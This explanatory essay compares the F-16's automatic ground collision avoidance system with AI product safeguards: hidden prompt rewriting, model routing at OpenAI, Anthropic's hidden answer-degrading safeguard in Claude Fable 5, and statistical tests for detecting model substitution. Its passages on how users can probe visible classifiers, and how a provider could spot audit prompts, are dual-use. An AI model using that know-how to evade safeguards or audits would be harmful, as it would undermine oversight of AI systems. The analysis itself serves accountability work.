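- About five seconds before a recovery, two arrowheads called chevrons appeared on the display in front of the windscreen and moved toward each other.
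- When they touched, the recovery began, and a voice called "Fly-up! Fly-up!"
- If the aircraft was too slow to climb properly, the voice called "Power! Power!"
- When the aircraft was clear of the terrain, the voice announced "You got it!" and the pilot had control again.

The last call is easy to overlook, but a pilot who has just been disoriented or unconscious needs to know who is flying.

Koltai, Ho and colleagues report in *Influence of Cultural, Organizational, and Automation Capability on Human Automation Trust* that test pilots disagreed about the chevrons. Supporters said the chevrons let a pilot recover before the system did. Opponents worried that pilots would use them to judge how close to the ground they could fly. Pilots who tested the system during development generally wanted the chevrons off by default, while those who tested it for operational use wanted them on.

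### Aircraft saved and aircraft lost

In December 2026 the head of Lockheed Martin's Israeli division said that Auto-GCAS had saved at least 13 pilots and 12 F-16s, according to NEWSru.co.il's *Израильские F-16 оснастят американской системой предотвращения столкновения с землей* (2026). The manufacturer gave this figure while announcing a sale to Israel, but it fits the Air Force's own numbers. In 2022 the Air Force Safety Center counted 11 F-16s, three F-22s and 15 people saved, according to Cremedas's *Software Saves Lives* (2022).

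A save is easier to identify in a fighter than in a car, because an unconscious pilot diving at the ground was clearly not about to react. Even so, Lockheed Martin considered only one of the three F-22 incidents a definite save, while the Safety Center counted all three. These totals exclude false activations, so they show that the system prevents crashes but not how often it intervenes unnecessarily.

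The FAA VAIL Project says that F-16s have had no ground collisions in the more than eight years since Auto-GCAS was installed, but this can only be true of the aircraft that have the system. The U.S. Air Force Accident Investigation Board (2021) found that an F-16 pilot became disoriented in cloud over Michigan in December 2020 and flew into the ground at up to 600 knots. Early F-16s have analog flight controls that could not run Auto-GCAS.

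Navigation failures make disorientation more likely and can also disable Auto-GCAS, which can't compare an aircraft's path with a map unless it knows where the aircraft is. The pilot in the Michigan crash had been dealing with a GPS fault and realigning the navigation system in flight, so under its first requirement Auto-GCAS might well have been inactive even if it had been installed. In December 2023 another F-16 lost both its main navigation system and the backup in bad weather off South Korea, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *F-16 Navigation System Failure in Bad Weather Led to Crash off Korea* (2024). The pilot ejected safely.

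The system is still spreading to more aircraft. Lockheed Martin (2019) announced that it was adding Auto-GCAS to the F-35 years ahead of the original 2026 date. Aviation Week's *U.S. Navy Set To Install Auto GCAS For F/A-18E/Fs, EA-18s* reports that the US Navy is about to install it on its Super Hornets and Growlers.

### Why pilots came to trust it

Lyons, Ho and colleagues (2015), in *Trust-Based Analysis of an Air Force Collision Avoidance System*, interviewed 15 test pilots who had flown with Auto-GCAS. The pilots said they trusted it mainly because it avoided false alarms. They also mentioned its reliability in tests, the chevrons, and the recovery maneuver, which matched the one they had been trained to fly.

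Koltai and colleagues asked test pilots to mark on a graph how much they trusted the system and how capable they thought it was. The 11 who did so tended to start with too little trust and end with only slightly too little. When asked how much automation they would accept, most chose a level at which the computer does the whole job and then must inform the human what it did. So these pilots could accept briefly losing control as long as they were told about it.

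Less encouragingly, several pilots thought their colleagues would benefit from the system but that they would not need it themselves. Three of the 15 said it would change how they flew, and one admitted to feeling more comfortable flying lower. If enough pilots fly lower as a result, they will offset some of the safety the system adds.

Koltai and colleagues acknowledge that test pilots who helped to develop a system are likely to think well of it. *A Longitudinal Field Study of Auto-GCAS Acceptance and Trust* (Ho, Sadler and colleagues, 2017) provides better evidence, covering the first year of interviews with ordinary F-16 pilots. These pilots generally liked the system and trusted it about as much as it deserved, partly because it had already saved lives. But the study found that the chevrons could change how pilots fly, as the test pilots had feared.

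### What carries over to airliners and cars

Crashes into the ground are unusually easy for Auto-GCAS to predict, because mountains don't move, the maps are good, and a computer can simulate the aircraft's next few seconds of flight well enough. The system intervenes only when a crash is very likely. Waiting that long does little harm, because the recovery still works.

The system also flies about the best escape available, so it and the pilot run out of time to avoid the ground at about the same moment. A car whose automatic system can only brake doesn't have this advantage, because at highway speed it has to start braking while the driver still has time to swerve.

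Slower aircraft have a similar problem, because they climb poorly but can turn tightly. The FAA VAIL Project gives them at least three possible recoveries: straight up, climbing left and climbing right. The system can then wait until all three are about to become impossible. *Multi-Trajectory Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System with Flight Tests (Project Have ESCAPE)* (Trombetta, 2016) explored the same approach for heavy aircraft. A car could likewise combine braking with steering, but it would need to confirm that the next lane was empty.

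Airliners have less to gain from such a system. NBAA (2026), the American business aviation association, credits warning systems with a 98% reduction in airline crashes of this kind over two decades. Airliners also have two pilots, who don't fly the 9 g turns that can make a fighter pilot pass out. An airliner carrying passengers can't pull up at 5 g. At 2 g, it would need about four times as much height to recover from the same dive, so the system would have to act much earlier and would interfere more often. If the system went on standby whenever the landing gear was down, as the F-16 prototype did, it would give no protection on the final approach.

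Carmakers could measure nuisance the way the developers did, by recording when attentive drivers brake for real obstacles and comparing that with the last moment the car could stop in time. Drivers would vary more than the test pilots did, so a threshold late enough to satisfy the most confident drivers might be too late to prevent many crashes.

The ranking of the requirements is harder to copy in cars. A fighter pilot who switches off Auto-GCAS mostly risks their own life and aircraft, so it makes sense to put the pilot's acceptance ahead of preventing every crash. Switching off a car's automatic braking also endangers pedestrians. The American braking standard tests mainly for failures to prevent collisions, which nearly reverses the ranking.

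## Hidden prompt rewriting and model switching in AI products

An AI chat product can override its user with no visible sign, either by rewriting the request before it reaches the AI model or by sending it to a different model from the one the user picked. The answer may look ordinary, whereas the F-16's ground collision system takes control so abruptly that no conscious pilot could miss it.

### From prompt to answer

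A prompt, which is a request to a chatbot or an image generator, typically goes through six steps. The order varies, and some products skip steps.

1. The product adds system instructions, which are the company's own directions to the model, such as a tone to use or topics to avoid.
2. Software may rewrite the prompt. An image generator could expand "a dog on a beach" into a paragraph that also specifies the breed, the light and the camera angle.
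3. Classifiers, which are programs that sort text into categories, check the request for signs of danger.
4. A router picks the model that will answer.
5. The model generates the answer.
6. Output filters check the answer and may block it, sometimes after the user has read the first few lines.

The user decides how to word the prompt and often which model to use. The company can override these choices by rewriting the prompt or routing it to another model. It can also alter how the chosen model works while it is running, so the user gets that model in name only. All three changes can happen without the user seeing them. System instructions can also conflict with what the user wants, and users usually can't read them. Users are much more likely to notice a blocked answer than any of these interventions.

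Classifiers may also react to text that the user didn't write. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, explains in *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable 5* that its checks cover everything the model reads, including files, web search results and saved memory. One web page could therefore trigger a switch during a harmless project.

### OpenAI's GPT-5 router

When OpenAI launched GPT-5 in August 2025, ChatGPT began choosing between models automatically. VentureBeat's *OpenAI returns old models to ChatGPT* reports that a router assigned each prompt to one of four versions of GPT-5, with an optional "thinking" mode for harder questions. Just after the launch, part of the router stopped working for much of a day. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said this made GPT-5 seem "way dumber".

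OpenAI had announced the router, but ChatGPT did not make clear which model had answered, so users blamed the model for the router's choices. Some wrote on Reddit that GPT-5 was worse than the older GPT-4o, according to AiNews' *Sam Altman addresses GPT-5 rollout issues, brings back GPT-4o for users*.

OpenAI responded quickly to the backlash reported in Goldman's *GPT-5’s model router ignited a user backlash against OpenAI* (2025). According to Axios' *OpenAI's big GPT-5 launch gets bumpy* (2025), Altman promised to bring back older models, and the company planned to make it clearer which model gave each response. Within days, users could choose between Auto, Fast and Thinking.

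Automatic switching has since become less common. In March 2026 The Decoder, a technology news site, reported that Auto had become an option users turn on in a settings menu. *ChatGPT Models Explained* (Leviim, 2026) reports that on 14 September 2026 OpenAI stopped moving chats on its Plus and Pro plans from the fast mode to a slower one. Business customers can still turn this switching on.

This router estimated how hard a question was. It did not check whether the user was about to do something dangerous, so it was not a machine backstop. A wrong choice usually produced a worse answer, and the user could ask again.

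### Sensitive conversations

In September 2025, OpenAI began testing its next router, a safety system that moved emotionally sensitive conversations to a model the company considered better suited to them. *OpenAI rolls out safety routing system, parental controls on ChatGPT* (Bellan, 2025) links the system to incidents in which ChatGPT models had validated users' delusions. One of these incidents led to a wrongful death lawsuit over a teenage boy who died by suicide after months of conversations with ChatGPT.

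OpenAI had mentioned the plan in advance, but many users discovered the switching for themselves. The timeline in lex-au, *Analysis of a Previously Undisclosed Safety Router in OpenAI's GPT Models*, a user's own account, runs as follows:

- On 2 September an OpenAI blog post described routing for people in "acute distress".
- On 27 September a post on X reported that prompts were going to an undocumented model called gpt-5-chat-safety.
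- On 28 September Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, confirmed that OpenAI was testing a safety router.

By then the trigger was broader than the blog post had suggested. The Decoder noted that Turley's statement covered any conversation on "sensitive or emotional topics", which must be far more common than acute distress. A broader trigger will catch more people who need help but will also switch models for someone writing a sad short story.

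According to Turley's statement, which the programmer and blogger Willison (2025) reproduced, the router handled each message separately and ChatGPT would name the active model "when asked". This is weak disclosure, because users have to suspect a switch before they think of asking, and by then the next message may already have gone back to the usual model. TechRadar's *OpenAI responds to furious ChatGPT subscribers* found that users also could not turn the routing off. So the system had an uncertain trigger, full authority over the choice of model, no override path and very little disclosure.

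In October 2026, OpenAI's help page *GPT-6 and other models in ChatGPT* stated that ChatGPT "can still switch automatically for safety." By late November, OpenAI had removed the sentence. It may have stopped this switching or just shortened the page.

### Security checks in Codex

OpenAI moved from switching models to asking the user in Codex, its programming tool. With GPT-5.3-Codex, OpenAI introduced classifiers that looked for signs of cyberattacks and sent suspicious requests to a less capable model. OpenAI's *Trusted access for cyber* acknowledged that these measures might affect legitimate security professionals, who could verify their identity to get fuller access.

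OpenAI apparently began switching models before it began notifying users. A message that seems to come from OpenAI, in the forum thread *Introducing GPT-5.3-Codex*, says the company planned to add notifications about the rerouting. The notices were in place by the end of April 2026. Vaughan (2026), in *Codex CLI Cyber Safety*, wrote that flagged requests went to GPT-5.2 and that the user saw a message about it.

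An OpenAI help page describes a different procedure for the newer GPT-5.6. A suspicious request triggers an extra check, and Codex notifies the user that the answer may take longer. The user can wait or retry with a faster, less capable model. If the request fails the check, Codex displays a message that it can't show the content.

This is a better design, because a false activation usually causes only a delay and the user decides whether to accept a weaker model. OpenAI also promises not to "silently switch models through this control", though the promise covers only this one procedure. A drawback of the trigger is that, after many risky-looking requests, the check can temporarily apply to everything a user sends to the two more capable GPT-5.6 models, even requests unrelated to security or biology.

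### The hidden safeguard in Claude Fable 5

On 9 June 2026 Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, a version of its most capable model with extra safeguards. Classifiers looked for requests about cyberattacks or dangerous biology and chemistry, and for attempts to copy the model's abilities. When they detected one, Fable visibly handed the request to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8.

A fourth safeguard was hidden. It applied to people who were building advanced language models of their own, for example by designing AI chips or the systems that train a model across many computers. Willison (2026) preserved the original wording from Anthropic's safety document, which said this safeguard would "not be visible to the user". Fable would keep answering, but less effectively. The document named three methods:

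- **Prompt modification** changes the text that the model receives.
- **Steering vectors** are numbers that software adds to the model's internal calculations to push its answers in a chosen direction.
- **Parameter-efficient fine-tuning** changes the model's behavior by training a small number of extra or existing values.

Anthropic expected this to affect about 0.03% of traffic, from fewer than 0.1% of organizations. The revised version of the document, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), explains that the company worried about speeding up other developers who might build equally risky systems without equally good safeguards. Anthropic's terms already prohibited using Claude to develop competing models.

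The AI researcher Nathan Lambert called the plan "appalling", according to Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s Fable is the most locked-down public model we’ve ever seen*, and critics feared that it would hold back academic research. A day after the release, Anthropic announced that flagged requests would visibly go to Opus 4.8 instead. The company apologized and said it had made "the wrong tradeoff", as Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reports in *After backlash, Anthropic says its AI will now tell users*. Willison welcomed the change but wanted Anthropic to drop the restriction altogether.

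Quiroz-Gutierrez also describes the hidden version as a switch to a less capable model, but the original document says that Fable would not fall back to another model. The difference matters to users because a product that switches models can label each answer with the right name, whereas the label "Fable 5" would not have shown whether Anthropic had weakened the model for that request.

Unlike Boeing, which left MCAS out of its pilots' manuals, Anthropic disclosed the safeguard, on page 13 of a 319-page document. But it did not plan to tell users when the safeguard acted, which is when they needed to know. Suppose the classifier mistook a student's project for an attempt to build a rival to Claude. According to another passage of the original document, which the blogger Zvi quotes in *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, Claude would "still respond helpfully". The student would get plausible but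 worse advice, look for the fault in the data or the code, and perhaps conclude that a good method does not work.

The modifications could also have unintended effects. Anthropic reports that early prototypes caused repeated reasoning failures. The company monitored the model for apparent distress and found no increase in the version it launched, but that doesn't show that this version worsened only the intended kind of answer.

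### Should a switch be silent?

In a statement that Willison reproduced, Anthropic said it originally hid the safeguard because this let it launch quickly with very few false positives. People can probe a visible safeguard, the company said, so making it robust takes time. It said a hidden one can also target requests more narrowly.

The argument has some force. If every flagged request produces a notice, a person with bad intentions can learn which requests the classifier flags. To compensate, the company may flag a wider range of requests, which would affect more innocent users. Anthropic describes Fable's safeguards as "intentionally broad" on its current help page.

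A notice can report a model switch without explaining what triggered it. One that a user copied into the discussion *Fable 5 is unusable at this point* said that safety measures had "flagged something in this session", that this sometimes happens in normal conversations, and that Opus 4.8 had taken over. It did not identify the flagged text. Even this notice has a drawback, because it reveals that the classifier reacted, but publishing the classifier's rules would have a much larger one.

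Silence is also worse for innocent users than for the people the safeguard targets. A well-funded company trying to build a rival model will test the advice it gets and may notice that it is poor. A student has less reason to be suspicious and fewer ways to check. In the decision rule for intervening, a notice reduces *C*, the harm of a false activation, because the user knows to get a second opinion.

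Two other common reasons for silence are clutter and cost. Users don't want a pop-up each time a router sets how long a model should think, but a small label with the model's name would solve this. Companies save money when a cheaper model answers, and a customer who notices may complain. Saving money can justify using a cheaper model, but not hiding it from someone who is paying for a better one. Companies can disclose these switches, as OpenAI does on its help page, which names the model that subscribers to the $200 plan will get once they use up their weekly allowance of GPT-6 Pro.

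A company might reasonably worry that a notice during an emotional conversation would make a distressed person feel judged or rejected. A model label would be gentler than a warning and would still show users that another model had answered.

### What users can see and change now

By late 2026 both companies had documented visible procedures for requests that raise security concerns. They differ in each of the four parts:

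| Part | Claude apps with Fable 5 or 5.1 | Codex with GPT-5.6 |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger | Classifiers that check everything the model reads | The current request or answer, or many recent risky requests |
| Authority | Can pass the request to an Opus model, which stays selected for the rest of the conversation | Can delay the answer or withhold it |
| Override path | Switch back, or choose a setting that pauses instead of switching | Retry with a less capable model |
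| Disclosure | A notice, and a label on the answer | A notice during the check, and a message if the answer is withheld |

The pause setting in Claude is useful because it replaces an automatic override with a choice. The user can reword the request or send it to the weaker model. Users of an earlier model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, chose whether to continue on another model, according to Anthropic's *Understanding Sonnet 4.5's safety filters*. Automatic switching, now the default, is more convenient, but a user who overlooks the notice may spend the rest of a long conversation with the weaker model.

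None of these controls overrides the classifier. If the user switches back to Fable and the flagged request is still in the conversation, the safeguards may act again. In this respect, the safeguards work like hard protection in an airliner, except that the company makes an exception for people whose work it has checked. Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Opus 5* describes verification programs for security and life sciences organizations.

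False activations are fairly common in some fields. *Anthropic Claude Fable 5 Safeguards Block Requests on Cybersecurity* (2026) reports that basic questions about cancer could trigger a model switch, though Anthropic said that more than 95% of Fable sessions ran without one. Anthropic advises against using Fable 5 or 5.1 for professional biology research.

The effect on performance is clearer in Terminal-Bench 2.1, a programming benchmark in which AI models complete realistic tasks by typing commands into a computer. Fable's safeguards switched models in 20.9% of the trials. Fable scored 84.3%, compared with 88.0% for the same model without these safeguards and 82.7% for Opus 4.8. The safeguards therefore removed about 70% of Fable's advantage over the older model. Chance may explain part of the gap, since the benchmark has only 89 tasks, but a programmer who relied on the 88.0% score would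 still get worse results than expected.

Anthropic also charges for some refusals issued before the model produces any output, including those in biology. It says this discourages coordinated attacks on the safeguards, and that false positives are rarest in the categories it bills. A biologist whom the classifier flags by mistake can pay for both the refusal and the weaker model's answer.

Disclosure is more complicated when another company's software sends requests to the model through an API. Anthropic's *Refusals and fallback* explains that Claude's API refuses a flagged request by default and usually names a broad category, such as "cyber". Developers can choose to have another model answer instead. The response then names that model and marks where it took over.

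After a switch, the API can send later messages in the conversation straight to the replacement model for about an hour. The answers to these messages carry no switch marker, because the first model never saw the messages. They still include the name of the model that wrote them, so a careful developer can detect the change.

The more serious weakness is that all this information goes to the developer's program. A person who uses a tutoring app built on Claude sees only what the app's maker chooses to show. OpenAI's API avoids substitution in this situation. OpenAI's *Cybersecurity checks* says that suspicious activity can lead to an error or a temporary loss of access, which customers can appeal. A sudden loss of access is more disruptive than a weaker answer, but users can tell that something is wrong.

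### Detecting a switch from outside

Researchers have also looked for ways to detect undisclosed model substitutions. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (2025) explains why this is hard. Customers see only the returned text, and the same model can give different answers to the same question. A dishonest company could also recognize test questions and send only those to the advertised model.

*Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (Zhu, Ye and colleagues, 2025) compares the company's answers with those of a genuine copy of the model that the tester runs. Suppose the tester gets one answer from the company and 99 from the genuine copy, scores all 100, and notes where the company's answer ranks. If the company is running the same model, its answer is equally likely to rank anywhere from 1st to 100th, so over many prompts the ranks should spread out evenly. If they bunch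 together, the models probably differ.

Zhu and colleagues tried their test on models that had been compressed, given harmful extra training, given hidden instructions or replaced entirely. With a limited number of prompts, it detected these changes better than earlier methods. Its prompts are hard to distinguish from ordinary use, so a company would have trouble recognizing the test.

The main limitation is that the tester needs a genuine copy of the model. Anyone can download an open-weight model, but Anthropic and OpenAI don't offer the models behind Claude and ChatGPT for download. Without a copy, a tester can compare this month's answers with last month's, but a difference might come from an ordinary update.

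Occasional switching is also much harder to detect than constant switching. A tester who needs 100 prompts to detect a complete substitution needs roughly 10,000 to detect one that affects a tenth of the answers. The average difference is a tenth as large, and the number of prompts needed is inversely proportional to the square of that difference.

The hidden safeguard in Fable 5 would have been nearly impossible to find this way. At 0.03% of traffic, a tester would have to sample about 10,000 typical requests for a 95% chance of including even one affected request. A single slightly worse answer would not stand out among the other 9,999. In September 2025, by contrast, ChatGPT users found OpenAI's safety router without statistics, because technical data from their conversations included the other model's name.

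### Differences from aircraft and cars

Unlike MCAS, an AI model's safeguards face some users who try to deceive them. The safeguards act when a user may be about to succeed at something harmful, not when the user is about to fail. An off switch for everyone would therefore defeat their purpose, although it can make sense for a car's emergency braking. Disclosing the safeguards can also help people get around them, whereas telling pilots about MCAS would not have made it less effective.

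An aircraft can't stop in midair while the pilot reads a message, but a chatbot can usually pause and ask the user before switching models. A company therefore has less excuse for switching first and explaining later. The exceptions are long tasks that the model carries out alone, where a pause might hold up the work for hours before anyone notices.

A weakened answer is also easier to overlook than an aircraft's nose dropping or a car braking suddenly. A pilot feels the pull on the column even without knowing its cause, but a reader who has never seen the better answer has nothing to compare the weaker one with, and may act on it weeks later. Many affected users will never know they have something to report, so complaints are an even poorer measure of false activations here than for phantom braking.

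AI companies can fix a bad design faster than aircraft makers can. Anthropic announced its reversal a day after launching Fable 5, while the FAA did not approve Boeing's redesign of MCAS until two years after the first crash. But AI companies can also make a safeguard worse just as quickly, and the results of an outside test apply only to the version running that day.
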